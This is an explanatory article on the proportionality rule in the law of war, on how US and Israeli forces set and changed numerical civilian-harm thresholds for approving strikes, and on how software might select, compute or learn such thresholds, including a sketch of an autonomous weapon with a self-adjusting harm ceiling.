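# Automated adjustment of civilian-harm thresholds in military targeting and the requirement of human judgement

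## The proportionality rule and how an attack is judged under it

A civilian-harm threshold is the number of expected civilian deaths above which an armed force sends a proposed attack to a higher commander or refuses it outright. Automated adjustment means letting software change that number without a person deciding on the change. These thresholds rest on the proportionality rule of international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war. The rule forbids an attack on a lawful target if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the military advantage the attacker anticipates. Whether software may change the thresholds depends on what the rule requires and at what stage of planning an attack someone applies it.

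### The text of the rule

States first wrote the rule into a treaty in 1977, in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Article 51(5)(b) prohibits an attack that "may be expected to cause incidental loss of civilian life", civilian injuries, damage to civilian property or a combination of these, if the harm "would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Article 57(2)(a)(iii) requires those who "plan or decide upon an attack" to "refrain from deciding to launch" one that fails this test. Under Article 57(2)(b), they must also cancel or suspend an attack already under way once it becomes apparent that the expected harm would be excessive.

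The proportionality rule covers only incidental harm, which is harm that civilians suffer from an attack on a military target. A separate rule, distinction, forbids attacks aimed at civilians, whatever the military advantage.

The United States has not ratified the Protocol, but Schmitt and Schauss (2019) note in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* that it accepts most of the provisions on targeting as customary law, which binds states regardless of which treaties they have joined. Gillard (2018), in *Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities*, also treats the Protocol's wording as an accurate statement of customary law, in both civil wars and wars between states.

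The criminal version of the rule is narrower. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, a person commits a war crime in an international armed conflict by intentionally launching an attack knowing that the harm would be "clearly excessive" in relation to the "overall" advantage. An attack can therefore breach the Protocol even if no one is guilty of a crime. Gisel's *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities* reports on a 2016 meeting in Quebec, where the International Committee of the Red Cross and Université Laval brought together about twenty military, academic and government experts. They agreed that "clearly" belongs to criminal law alone and that narrow readings of the crime should not affect how the rule for armed forces is interpreted. A planning rule drafted from the criminal text would be laxer than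 the law of war allows.

### A judgement made in advance

Because the rule refers to "expected" harm and "anticipated" advantage, an attack is judged on what the attacker could reasonably expect before launching it. Schmitt (2013), a professor of international law, gives the case of an attacker who reasonably expects five incidental deaths and causes fifteen. The attack still complied with the rule if five deaths were not excessive relative to the anticipated advantage. Likewise, a commander who expects excessive civilian deaths and attacks anyway has broken the rule, even if no civilians turn out to be there.

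Past results are still relevant. One of the Quebec experts pointed out that when damage assessments keep differing from the forecasts, the forecasts for later attacks ought to change. An attacker who repeatedly expects to harm five civilians but harms fifteen cannot reasonably keep expecting to harm five.

### Two predictions and a comparison

The philosopher Zając (2023) divides the judgement into estimating the harm, assessing the military advantage and deciding whether the harm is excessive. He takes this division from the legal scholar Daniele Amoroso. The three parts are different kinds of task, and they can be split between different people or between a person and a program.

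Armed forces produce the harm estimate by collateral damage estimation, a procedure that predicts what a given weapon will do to the people and buildings around a given target at a given time. It might predict, for example, whether a 2,000-pound bomb on a bridge will bring down the block of flats beside it. Zając calls this work physics rather than ethics, and armies already use software for it. Gillard argues that the estimate must include harm that occurs in several steps, as when an attack on a power station stops a water purification plant and civilians fall ill. Schmitt and Schauss also count foreseeable indirect harm, but they report that the US Defense Department's manual leaves out remote harm on the ground that nobody can predict it accurately. Two estimates of the same strike can therefore differ because the people who made them disagree about the law, even if neither model contains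 an error.

Assessing military advantage also requires a prediction, though a looser one. The planner must forecast what the attack will do to the enemy and then decide how much that effect is worth. Gillard excludes political and economic gains, damage to civilian morale and anything merely speculative. The value of the remaining gains depends heavily on circumstances. In Schmitt's example, destroying a command post early in a war yields more than destroying the same post when the enemy is already in disarray. Destroying a tank that is firing on one's own troops is worth more than destroying one far behind the lines. The planner can also assess advantage over an operation larger than one strike. During the Second World War the Allies attacked the Pas de Calais to draw German attention away from Normandy, and Gillard observes that those attacks make sense only when one counts the advantage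 of the landing. She insists that the planner then count the civilian harm over the same wider operation.

Excessiveness is a comparison of values. No measurement settles it, because civilian deaths and military gains have no common unit.

Schmitt and Schauss set out the whole judgement in a formula that shows where prediction stops. On the harm side, the planner multiplies the value of each civilian or object at risk by the probability of harm to it, and adds up the results. On the other side stands the value of the desired military effect multiplied by the probability of achieving it. That probability is itself a product of three terms:

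P(effect) = P(correct identification) × P(killing or damaging the target) × strength of the link between that damage and the desired effect

In an invented example, planners want to disrupt an insurgent group by killing its leader. They are 80 per cent sure that he is in the building and 90 per cent sure that the bomb would kill him if he is. They put the chance that his death would really disrupt the group at 50 per cent, since a deputy might take over. Multiplying these gives a 36 per cent chance of disruption (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.36). Six neighbours each face a one-in-three chance of death, which makes two expected deaths. The planners must decide whether two expected deaths are excessive for a 36 per cent chance of disrupting the group, and they cannot settle that by further multiplication. Schmitt and Schauss write "excessive relative to" where an ordinary formula would have a "greater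 than" sign, and they warn that using their formulae mechanically would badly distort what they meant.

It is unsettled whether unlikely harm should count for less in the proportionality assessment. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, records that its experts split on the question. A minority thought it should, and Schmitt and Schauss agree with them. The majority held that harm counts in full if it is reasonably expected and not at all if it is speculative. For a 10 per cent chance of killing ten people, the minority would count one death, while the majority would count ten or none, depending on whether they regard a 10 per cent chance as an expectation. Software that reports a single average therefore applies the minority view, possibly without its designers realising it.

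Prediction and value are also not quite as separate as the three-part division suggests. Gisel describes the process as assigning values to the military advantage and the civilian harm and then comparing them, and assigning those values already involves moral choices. The Quebec experts generally held that every civilian life weighs the same in law. They ranked life above property, and one suggestion was that every commander would destroy thirty shops to spare ten people. They could not agree on whether property damage might ever be grave enough to outweigh a single death. An estimate that counts only deaths avoids most of these questions, but it leaves out injuries and damage to homes, both of which the rule expressly includes.

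### The reasonable commander

The treaty gives no scale for "excessive", so lawyers compare a decision with what a "reasonable military commander" would have concluded. The phrase comes from a committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The committee accepted that commanders with different doctrine, combat experience and national histories would differ in close cases, but it expected many of them to agree when harm was clearly disproportionate. In 2003 the tribunal's judges put the test in more general terms in the case of Stanislav Galić, who commanded Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo. They asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making sensible use of the available information, could have foreseen excessive civilian casualties.

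The test excuses an honest mistake that a careful officer would also have made. It does not excuse a commander who ignores intelligence they already have, and Zając would also not excuse one who places an absurdly high value on a useless position. Some writers Gisel surveys hold senior officers to a stricter standard than junior ones because senior officers have more information.

The standard gives much clearer answers in extreme cases than in those in between. Military manuals treat bombarding a village because of one sniper as disproportionate, and an air strike on an ammunition dump as proportionate even if a farmer is ploughing the next field. One Quebec expert saw no straight answer for an attack that would kill Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, then leader of the Islamic State group, and two junior commanders, along with about fifteen civilians, and would damage a nearby school. Most of the others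 thought that the law could work with such a margin of appreciation, since commanders share an understanding of its outer limits. Some still regretted that states publish so little about what they consider excessive. Because the military advantage differs between attacks, a fixed number of acceptable civilian deaths may fall within that margin for one attack but outside it for another.

The test refers to a commander, but whether the law therefore requires a human to make the judgement is a separate and disputed question.

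### Precautions come first

An attack can pass the proportionality test and still be unlawful. Article 57 separately obliges the attacker to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and to choose weapons and tactics that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. Suppose a strike on a headquarters would kill four civilians, and that this would not be excessive. If an available smaller bomb would destroy the same building without killing any civilians, the attacker must use it. Schmitt and Schauss state that the duty to take feasible precautions applies even when the attack is proportionate.

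The order is also practical, because planners do not know what civilian harm is left to weigh until they have chosen the weapon, the hour and the angle of approach. These choices can also change the expected military advantage. An attack at night may spare office workers, but fewer enemy fighters may be in the building.

According to the Quebec experts, US forces assess proportionality at the end of the process, after taking precautions, while some European forces assess it early and then repeatedly, including at the end. All the experts agreed that the process must end with this assessment. Some preferred the American sequence because it saves effort. Others saw a danger that a staff that has taken every precaution will assume any remaining harm is proportionate. A harm threshold creates the opposite risk, that a staff whose estimate is under the limit will stop looking for ways to lower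 it.

### Where estimation and approval happen

The United States organises deliberate attacks in a joint targeting cycle of six phases, and NATO uses a close equivalent. The phases overlap, and staffs return to earlier ones as information changes. An attack on an imaginary arms depot beside a row of houses can illustrate the phases.

The cycle begins with the commander's objectives, which here might include cutting the enemy's supply of rockets. In target development, analysts identify the depot, verify that it holds weapons and rank it against other targets. In capabilities analysis, which comes next, the staff compares weapons and ways of delivering them, and estimates the collateral damage. The inputs to the estimate include the precision and blast of the weapon, the tactics of the attack, the construction of the houses and the likelihood that people are inside. The duty to minimise harm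 applies most directly at this stage, because each option that the staff tries yields a new estimate.

The commander decides in the fourth phase, when aircraft or artillery are also assigned to the task. The estimate of civilian harm has two uses here, and confusing them causes much of the trouble in debates about thresholds. Military policy uses it to determine which commander may approve the attack, with greater likely harm requiring a more senior officer. It also supplies one side of the legal judgement of proportionality, which the approving commander completes by weighing the military advantage. Schmitt states explicitly that the estimation method does not resolve whether an attack is lawful. The Quebec experts similarly described it as a scientific and statistical tool that supports one half of the assessment.

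In the next phase, execution, the duty to suspend or cancel the attack takes effect if the crew sees children in the yard of the houses, but modern pilots often release weapons at pre-programmed coordinates without seeing the target. In the last phase, the staff assesses the results and should use them to correct the next round of estimates.

Much of war leaves no time for six phases. When troops call for artillery support, officers in an operations centre quickly check where the shells would land and whether people live there or protected sites are nearby. The leader of the centre then decides, with advice from an artillery specialist and a lawyer. A patrol caught in an ambush usually has neither the information nor the opportunity to weigh anything properly. The rule still applies in these cases, but fewer precautions are feasible and the estimate is poorer. The faster the decision, the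 more the commander depends on whatever figure is already on the screen.

### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Software can be used in this process in two ways that people often confuse in public debate. A decision support system gives people estimates, options or recommendations, and a person decides on the attack. Zając adopts the US Defense Department's definition of an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without ...".

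With decision support, software may estimate the harm while the commander assesses the military advantage and decides whether the harm would be excessive. With an autonomous weapon, no commander looks at the particular target once the weapon is active, so either a person has made the judgement beforehand or the machine must make some version of it. Zając argues that people can sometimes validly assess advantage and excessiveness hours or even days before a strike. That is plausible for a fixed bunker but much less so for a moving column, whose importance may change within the hour. In 2013, Schmitt expected autonomous weapons to estimate harm about as reliably as existing methods did, but doubted that engineers would soon be able to program them to assess military advantage. The performance of present-day models would need to be tested. He was more certain that a person who launches an autonomous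 weapon where excessive harm is likely has violated the rule, whatever the machine computes afterwards.

Automated adjustment of a threshold does not require an autonomous weapon. A program that raises an approval threshold from five expected civilian deaths to ten does not select targets or fire weapons, and a person still approves every strike. But a colonel can now approve an attack expected to kill eight civilians, which would have needed a general's approval the day before.

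## Numerical thresholds for civilian harm and who has changed them

Raising an approval threshold changes which officer decides on a strike, but not what the law allows. The two are easy to confuse, because a report that an army "permitted" 20 civilian deaths per strike could refer to several kinds of rule. The kind of rule also matters for automation, because some of these numbers are much closer to the legal judgement than others.

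### Four kinds of limit

The legal line is the excessiveness judgement, which has no fixed number.

An armed force may set itself an approval threshold, which is the number of expected civilian deaths above which a higher commander must decide whether to approve a strike. A harm ceiling is the number above which nobody may approve it. Neither takes the military advantage into account. A cumulative limit caps the expected civilian deaths from all strikes over a day or a whole campaign, so it can block a strike that would pass every other test.

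Suppose a colonel may approve strikes with up to five expected civilian deaths. One proposed target is a lone lookout at home with his family, and the estimate is three deaths. The colonel has the authority to approve this strike, but if losing one lookout would barely affect the enemy, three deaths are excessive and the strike is unlawful. Another proposed target is an artillery battery that is shelling a trapped battalion, with an estimate of twelve deaths. The colonel needs a general's approval for this strike, but it may well be lawful because stopping the shelling could save hundreds of soldiers. If the colonel orders it without asking, he breaks his army's rules but not necessarily the proportionality rule.

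Armed forces can account for military advantage by setting different thresholds for different kinds of target. A table that allows 30 civilian deaths for the head of an organisation and none for a foot soldier contains a rough valuation of each target. A person or program that edits this table comes much closer to judging whether civilian harm is excessive than one that edits a single threshold for all targets.

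### From floor space to a casualty estimate

The United States called its approval thresholds non-combatant casualty cut-off values, or NCVs. *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction to the armed forces from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gives the most detailed public description of how they worked. The President and the Secretary of Defense set the NCV for each operation in its rules of engagement. If they set none, the head of the combatant command (one of the large headquarters that run US operations) could issue one. When the casualty estimate for a strike exceeded the NCV, the command had to forward the target to the Secretary or the President, unless they had delegated the decision.

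Analysts worked through up to five levels of estimation to determine whether a strike would exceed the NCV. The first four relied mainly on distances. An analyst looked up the radius within which a weapon endangers civilians and measured how far the nearest civilian building stood from the target. At the third level, for example, the radius ended where an unprotected person had less than a 10 per cent chance of a serious wound. If the building lay outside the radius, the analyst recorded the risk as "low" and stopped. If it lay inside, the analyst tried another weapon or another fuse. The analyst usually moved to the fifth level, and estimated how many people the strike would hurt, only if these changes failed. Some targets, such as buildings with both military and civilian uses, went to the fifth level regardless.

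The estimate for each affected building came from a short formula:

casualty estimate = (affected floor area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

The number of people came from a table of typical densities for homes, schools, shops and so on, by day and by night, unless analysts had better intelligence about the building. The casualty factor had two possible values. For people indoors, it was 0.25 if the building stood wholly in the outer half of the weapon's radius, and 1.0 if any part stood in the inner half.

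A hypothetical three-storey block of flats, 50 feet by 40 feet, has 6,000 square feet of floor space, and half of that, 3,000 square feet, lies within the radius. The table gives four people per 1,000 square feet at night and one by day. If the block stands in the outer half of the radius, the estimate is three casualties at night (3 × 4 × 0.25) and 0.75 by day, which the analyst rounds up to one. If a corner of the block reaches into the inner half, the estimates rise to twelve at night and three by day. With an NCV of five, the local commander could approve the first strike at any hour, but the second would be restricted to "day attack only". Moving the aim point by a few metres might be enough to take the corner out of the inner half and remove that restriction.

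The Joint Chiefs of Staff told analysts never to present such a figure as a precise "casualty count". The method left out people whose presence nobody could predict, such as pedestrians and passing drivers, and it assumed that every weapon would work as designed. The method's glossary includes the injured as casualties, whereas press accounts usually describe the NCV as a number of deaths.

Under an NCV of zero, an estimate of even a tenth of a casualty exceeded the limit, because analysts rounded totals up to the next whole number. But a strike that passed at one of the earlier levels never received a casualty estimate, so it could meet the limit despite some risk to people nearby.

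The instruction treats the threshold as separate from the law of war. It allows for policy limits stricter than that law, and it states that nothing in the method "limits or increases the rights and obligations" of a commander under it. Geoffrey Corn, a scholar of military law, similarly interprets the NCV as a guide to when a commander should refer a decision to a higher authority. On his reading, it was never meant to determine how much civilian harm is proportionate.

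### When the NCV began

Published accounts disagree about when the NCV began. The National (2024), an Abu Dhabi newspaper, dates the system from 2001 to 2018, while other writers say the United States introduced it in 2011.

US forces had a common method for predicting casualties by August 2007, so they did not begin counting expected casualties in 2011. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009), an earlier edition of the same instruction, replaced a manual of that date on estimating "collateral damage and casualties for conventional weapons". Joint doctrine does not give a date for the first numerical limit, because each operation's rules of engagement set the number. The best evidence for that date is testimony in the trade newspaper Defense Daily, which reported in 2021 that numerical limits followed the attacks of September 2001 and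 had come to be called NCVs by 2011.

Peter Gersten, a retired US Air Force officer who headed the cell that operated Predator drones at the start of the war in Afghanistan, has described how the US military came to set numerical limits on civilian harm. On 7 October 2001, the first day of the war, a drone found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar leaving his house in Kandahar. The American air commander wanted to strike, but a military lawyer watching the same pictures in Florida objected that the four people around Omar were civilians. Gersten was sure they were bodyguards but could not prove it, and Omar drove away. Gersten told Defense Daily that several months later US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East and Afghanistan, held a conference to agree in advance on how many civilian deaths a strike could risk. With an allowance of six, a commander who saw four bystanders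 could go ahead, and the lawyers would have to drop their objections. For the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the limit was 30.

Gersten is recalling, some twenty years later, a dispute in which he still thinks the lawyer was wrong, but his account complicates Corn's. Corn describes cases above the threshold, in which a commander has to ask for approval. Gersten describes a case below it, in which the number was supposed to settle whether the strike was acceptable. Any approval threshold can be used in both ways, but only the first use is legally safe, because an allowance of six deaths does not show that four are acceptable for a given target.

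### Zero for a foot soldier, thirty for bin Laden

By the time of the campaign against the Islamic State group in Iraq and Syria, the NCV varied with the target. Gersten, by then a deputy commander in the campaign, told Defense Daily that a low-level enemy commander typically had an NCV of zero, while Osama bin Laden would have had 30. The National also gives 30 for bin Laden. The NCV stayed at zero for most targets through much of the Obama administration, until the rules loosened at the end of 2016.

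When Gersten expected a strike to exceed the limit, he asked for a higher one. He recalled waking General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, in the middle of the night to request an NCV of 15. By Gersten's count, Austin told him to do what he thought best "100 times out of 100". Perhaps Gersten asked only when the case was strong, in which case the threshold had already led him to drop weaker ones. Or perhaps the referral had become a formality. A record of the requests he decided not to make would help distinguish these explanations, but his account does not include one.

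People who have studied these campaigns disagree about whether low limits protected civilians. Chris Woods, then director of the monitoring group Airwars, argued that civilian harm falls when senior leaders tell commanders that the limit is one or five, and that it can get out of control as the limit rises. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, argued that the limit of zero went far beyond what the law requires and backfired, because it lengthened the war and gave the Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. Neither man gave Defense Daily figures that would separate the effect of the limit from other factors. The rules loosened during the battle for Mosul, when the fighting was moving through a crowded city, so civilian deaths would probably have risen under any limit.

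A threshold can do little when the estimate is wrong, as one strike from that battle shows. On 17 March 2017 an American aircraft bombed a building in west Mosul to kill two snipers on the second floor. More than 100 civilians died. According to the Defense Department, the bomb set off explosives that Islamic State fighters had planted there. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance of the building for two days, and the general who approved the strike did not know that the civilians were inside. The investigating officer concluded that the general would have refused if he had known. A lower limit would not have helped, because any estimate the general compared with it would have left out the people who died.

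### Why the Pentagon dropped the NCV

The Defense Department removed the NCV from its doctrine in 2018. Mike Howard, a spokesman, told Defense Daily that the department "did not find them to be either effective or useful". The department described the removal as one of the lessons of the campaign against the Islamic State and included it in a new, classified edition of the instruction. Analysts continued to estimate civilian harm after the department dropped the fixed number.

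Some of the department's critics agreed that the number had been of little use. Marc Garlasco, who once selected targets for the Pentagon and later investigated air strikes for the United Nations, said that the department rarely checked its predictions against actual deaths. For the 2003 invasion of Iraq, his team had relied on old census figures. He questioned the use of comparing an unreliable estimate with any limit. Larry Lewis, who wrote a study of civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, also reported differences between predicted and actual harm. Howard replied that the department could not practically isolate how well a particular estimation tool worked because so many things affect the outcome of a strike, but Lewis strongly disagreed.

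Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, a former adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, defended the NCV on other grounds. Without a number, she said, nothing forces commanders to discuss how many civilian casualties are acceptable before they enter a new theatre of war. Her argument holds even if the estimates are quite inaccurate, because a rough figure will still make officers consult their superiors, although sometimes about the wrong strikes. Garlasco's objection is more damaging if staffs treat an estimate below the limit as clearance, which is how Gersten described the NCV's original purpose. Estimates that are regularly too low would then allow dangerous strikes to go ahead without senior review.

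### Israel's limits in Gaza from October 2023

On 7 October 2023 Hamas and allied fighters attacked Israel, killing about 1,200 people and taking some 250 hostages. Kingsley and colleagues at the New York Times reported in *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (2024) that Israel's military leadership issued a new order at 1 p.m. that day, allowing mid-ranking officers to approve strikes that each endangered up to 20 civilians. The reporters interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials. They also reviewed dozens of military documents, according to the Israeli news site Ynet's summary of the investigation, *IDF changed rules of engagement shortly after October 7 attack, report claims*, which makes their account stronger than one based only on anonymous interviews.

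In earlier rounds of fighting with Hamas, officers had approved most strikes only after concluding that no civilian would be hurt. They sometimes accepted up to five civilian casualties, and rarely ten or more. The order raised that number, gave approval authority to lower-ranking officers and widened the range of targets. The New York Times, in a passage reproduced by the website Political Wire, reported that the military could now strike ordinary fighters at home among relatives and neighbours, instead of only when they were alone outside. The wider range of targets may matter most in law, because the military advantage weighed against civilian harm is far smaller for an ordinary fighter than for an enemy leader, even when the limit for both is 20.

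Senior officers could exceed the limit of 20, so it was a threshold for approval rather than a ceiling on harm. Ynet reports that in some strikes on Hamas leaders, they knowingly endangered more than 100 civilians. Daily Sabah, a Turkish newspaper summarising the same investigation, reports "as many as 100" on a few occasions. None of these accounts mentions a number above which nobody could approve a strike.

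A second order, issued at 10.50 p.m. on 8 October, allowed strikes in Gaza to endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total, equivalent to 25 strikes at the full allowance of 20. The military removed this limit two days later, and officers could then approve any number of strikes that they considered lawful. Israeli military sources told the New York Times that the limit had been a precaution to keep down the number of daily strikes. Schmitt told the newspaper that mid-ranking officers might have read it as a quota. Both accounts could be true, since people may treat a maximum as an allowance to be used.

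In November 2023 the military tightened its rules again and, according to Ynet, halved the number of civilians whom officers could endanger in low-priority strikes. Halving a limit of 20 would leave 10, which is still twice the five that officers had sometimes accepted before the war.

The Israeli figure of 20 and the American figure of 30 are not directly comparable. In accounts of the Israeli order, the 20 are civilians "endangered" or "at risk", and the number at risk can be well above the number of expected deaths. The American figure was supposed to count expected casualties, including the injured. Comparing types of target is more informative. In Gersten's account, a low-level commander typically had an NCV of zero, while the Israeli order allowed officers to endanger up to 20 civilians to kill a fighter of no rank.

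The published totals cannot show how many deaths resulted from the order's new limits on civilian harm. Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* notes that the New York Times drew on the group's records of 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people. But Israel also dropped nearly 30,000 munitions in the first weeks of the war, more than in the following eight months combined, and the heavier bombing would have killed more people under the old limits too.

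The death toll of a single strike also does not show how many deaths officers expected. In 2014 the Israeli military telephoned the neighbours of Shaldan al-Najjar, a senior figure in Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and dropped a small warning charge on his roof before bombing his house. Everyone left, including al-Najjar, and nobody died. On 10 October 2023 the military gave no warning before bombing a house he was visiting, and the strike killed him and 20 members of his extended family. That toll matches the new limit exactly, but officers may have expected more or fewer deaths. The lack of warning is relevant to the separate duty to take precautions.

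The Israeli magazine +972 had earlier reported a similar finding. According to The National's summary, its investigation alleged that thousands of strikes hit low-level Hamas members in their homes, based on possibly outdated information and with little regard for the civilians inside.

### Counting civilians by their telephones

An officer allowed to endanger up to 20 civilians needs to know how many are in the building. In earlier operations, Israeli intelligence usually watched the building itself. After 7 October, according to Ynet, the military often relied instead on a simple statistical model based mainly on mobile-phone activity across a wide area around the target. The New York Times called the model crude. Aircraft sometimes struck only hours after analysts identified a target, which left little time to check the estimate against other information.

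The danger lies in applying a district-wide average to a single building. In a hypothetical case, phone activity in a district has fallen to a quarter of its normal level after an evacuation order. A model that scales down every building's occupancy by the same share would estimate ten people in a block that normally houses forty. But families who stayed behind may have gathered there because the block has a cellar, and sixty people may be inside, some with dead phones. The officer sees an estimate of ten, below the limit of twenty, and approves a strike that endangers three times as many people as the limit allows, even though nobody has changed the limit.

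The American density tables had already used averages to make estimates for each type of building, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff based those tables on maximum densities, which raises the estimate. They also allowed a refined estimate to be used only while the intelligence behind it was current.

Phone data could improve on such tables, since current data would be better than a twenty-year-old census. Two years before the war in Gaza, Garlasco described work with an American university on using combined phone data to show when people are in an area that planners intend to strike. According to the published account, the model in Gaza lacked a routine check on the building itself.

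### The replies

The Israeli military confirmed to the New York Times that it had changed its rules after 7 October. JTA, a Jewish news agency, reports that the military also insisted it had "consistently been employing means and methods that adhere to the rules of law". It cited the scale of the Hamas attack and fighters who operate among civilians and from tunnels. A senior officer told the Times that in the first hours the military believed Israel's existence was at stake. The officer said that Hamas fighters were still inside the country, Hezbollah might invade from Lebanon, and the air force had to carry out thousands of strikes quickly, which meant letting more officers approve them.

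Part of this reply is sound in law. The proportionality rule contains no figure, whether 20 or five, and an army does not break it merely by raising its own threshold. Military advantage can also be greater in an emergency. But the argument is strongest for fighters who were taking part in the attack or preparing another, and weakest for a low-ranking member at home with his family several weeks later, a case the military's general statement does not address.

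Before the war in Gaza, Deptula and Gersten defended wide discretion for commanders. They were discussing American operations, not judging Israel's orders, but their reasoning applies to both. Deptula pointed out that an attack can be lawful even when the attacker is nearly certain that civilians will die. Otherwise, he argued, fighters could make themselves immune from attack by surrounding themselves with civilians. Gersten thought that a fixed number was poorly suited to the confusion and speed of combat, and that commanders spend their careers learning to make such judgements and to answer for them. These arguments weigh against treating any number as the legal limit. They don't support a high number for unimportant targets, and Gersten's case for judgement would apply equally against a standing allowance of 20 and a standing limit of zero.

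Robert Goldman, an expert on the law of war who spoke to The National, questioned the military advantage gained "in attack after attack" in Gaza. He also said courts will find individual cases hard to decide, because a prosecutor has to reconstruct what the commander knew at the time, how good the intelligence was and whether a smaller weapon was available. In October 2024 a strike in Beit Lahia, in northern Gaza, killed between 40 and 70 people. An Israeli officer privately told the BBC that the target was one Hamas spotter with binoculars. A former Israeli pilot thought a bomb meant for one room or one floor had probably brought down the whole house by mistake. If he is right, the death toll is not evidence of the limit in force that day.

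### People changed the limits

In every case these reports describe, people changed the thresholds, and no report describes a program that raised or lowered one by itself. In the United States, the President, the Secretary of Defense and senior commanders set the NCV for each operation, a general raised it over the telephone, and the Pentagon abolished it. In Israel, the high command issued the order of 7 October and imposed and removed the daily limit, and the military later tightened the rules.

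Militaries also used software for tasks other than setting thresholds, such as suggesting targets and estimating civilian harm. Israel used up its pre-war list of targets within days, and officers then relied heavily on a system called the Gospel, which combined phone calls, satellite images and location data to suggest new ones. A database called Lavender held the telephone numbers and addresses of suspected militants, and six officers told the New York Times that such databases were sometimes out of date. Israel also used a phone-based model to estimate how many civilians were near a target. In the United States, a program called the Digital Imagery Exploitation Engine automated parts of the casualty estimate.

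These tools changed how much harm the limits allowed. When a model undercounts the people in a building, a strike that would have exceeded the threshold can fall below it. A system that finds targets faster raises the total number of deaths officers may accept, because a limit on each strike does not restrict the number of strikes. In Gaza, the daily limit was lifted after two days.

Israel's commanders also changed the rules quickly without software. On the day of the attack, they issued a timestamped written order that raised the civilian-harm threshold, lowered the rank required to approve strikes and widened the list of targets. Because of that order, journalists could later ask the military why it had made the change.

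## How software could set or shift a threshold

When commanders change a threshold by order, the new number applies to every strike until someone issues another order. Software could instead change the number from one target to the next. Lawyers and engineers have suggested several ways to do this, which differ greatly in how much control they leave to people.

### Five functions

Software can affect a threshold in five ways. The invented examples below start from a rule that a colonel may approve strikes expected to kill up to five civilians.

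| Function | Invented example | Does the threshold change without a person deciding on the change? |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating harm | A program predicts that a strike would kill four civilians. The threshold stays at five. | No |
| Selecting a value | Generals have fixed a threshold of five for trucks and eight for rocket launchers. A program classifies the target as a launcher and applies eight. | Yes |
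| Computing a value | Generals have written a rule that adds one to the threshold for each launcher in a group. A program counts four launchers and arrives at nine. | Yes |
| Learning a value | A program finds that generals approved nearly every request up to twelve in the past month, and moves the threshold to twelve. | Yes |
| Recommending a value | A program proposes nine, and a general signs the change. | No |

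Only selecting, computing and learning count as automated adjustment. They differ in how much people have seen in advance. When a program selects, somebody has approved every number it can apply, so the main danger is that it picks the wrong one. When it computes, people have approved the rule but perhaps not all of its results. Generals who had groups of four launchers in mind may not have noticed that their rule allows 23 deaths for a group of eighteen. When it learns, nobody has even written down the rule.

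An update to the model that estimates civilian harm can allow more strikes even if the threshold stays the same. If the update lowers the estimates for the same buildings by 20 per cent, a threshold of ten allows strikes that the old model would have put at up to 12.5. If an army required a general's signature for every new threshold but let engineers update the model freely, an update could still allow more strikes without a general's approval.

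When software only makes recommendations, a person formally remains in charge, but whether their approval is a real decision depends on how people treat the recommendations. Some software would not make recommendations at all. *Toward Modeling and Automating Ethical Decision Making* describes tools that would give soldiers morally relevant information, as an alternative to replacing them with robots.

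### A ceiling that moves with the tank

In 2012 Human Rights Watch argued in *Losing Humanity* that nobody could program a robot to reproduce the human judgement that proportionality requires. Schmitt replied in 2013 by sketching how an autonomous weapon might take military advantage into account. Before the mission, people would set a base ceiling on civilian harm for a type of target, such as a tank, at a level they judged generally proportionate. Operators could adjust the base for the phase of the war or the area of operations. Schmitt admitted that choosing the base would be "a very subjective endeavour".

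Because military advantage depends so heavily on circumstances, he wanted the base to be very conservative. The weapon could then refine it for variables that people had specified. If it identified a concentration of tanks, it could raise the ceiling on civilian harm, since massed tanks pose a greater threat and destroying each one is worth more than if it were alone. It could also adjust the ceiling according to whether a tank was heading towards the battlefront or away from it. An operator's change to the base is a human decision, but the weapon's refinements are automated adjustment, because the weapon computes a new ceiling by a rule that people wrote.

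Schmitt gives no figures, so the ones here are invented. The base ceiling is two expected civilian deaths. The weapon adds one for a concentration, adds one if the tank is moving towards the front and subtracts one if it is moving away. The proposed attack is expected to cause 2.5 civilian deaths.

| Target | Ceiling | Attack with an estimate of 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Single tank, stationary | 2 | Refused |
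| Single tank, moving to the front | 3 | Allowed |
| Single tank, moving away | 1 | Refused |
| Tank in a concentration, stationary | 3 | Allowed |
| Tank in a concentration, moving to the front | 4 | Allowed |
| Tank in a concentration, moving away | 2 | Refused |

The same expected harm is acceptable in three cases and unacceptable in the other three. That is roughly how proportionality is supposed to work, and a single fixed limit could not produce that result. The American NCV still left a commander to weigh each strike, but with Schmitt's weapon nobody looks at the particular tank, so the ceiling has to replace the judgement of whether the expected harm is excessive.

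The rule also has gaps that its drafters might not notice. Suppose the weapon finds ten stationary tanks in a concentration and attacks them one at a time. It may accept three expected deaths for each of the first nine tanks and two for the last, which by then is alone, for a total of 29. Each attack is within its ceiling, but the rule does not add up the expected deaths across attacks.

Direction of travel is a rough guide to military importance. A tank driving away from the front may be retreating, or it may be taking a roundabout route to attack from the side. On a winding road, a program that used only the tank's heading could move the ceiling from three to one and back within a minute, allowing the attack, refusing it and allowing it again, although the crew's plans had not changed. An officer with a map would probably not make this mistake.

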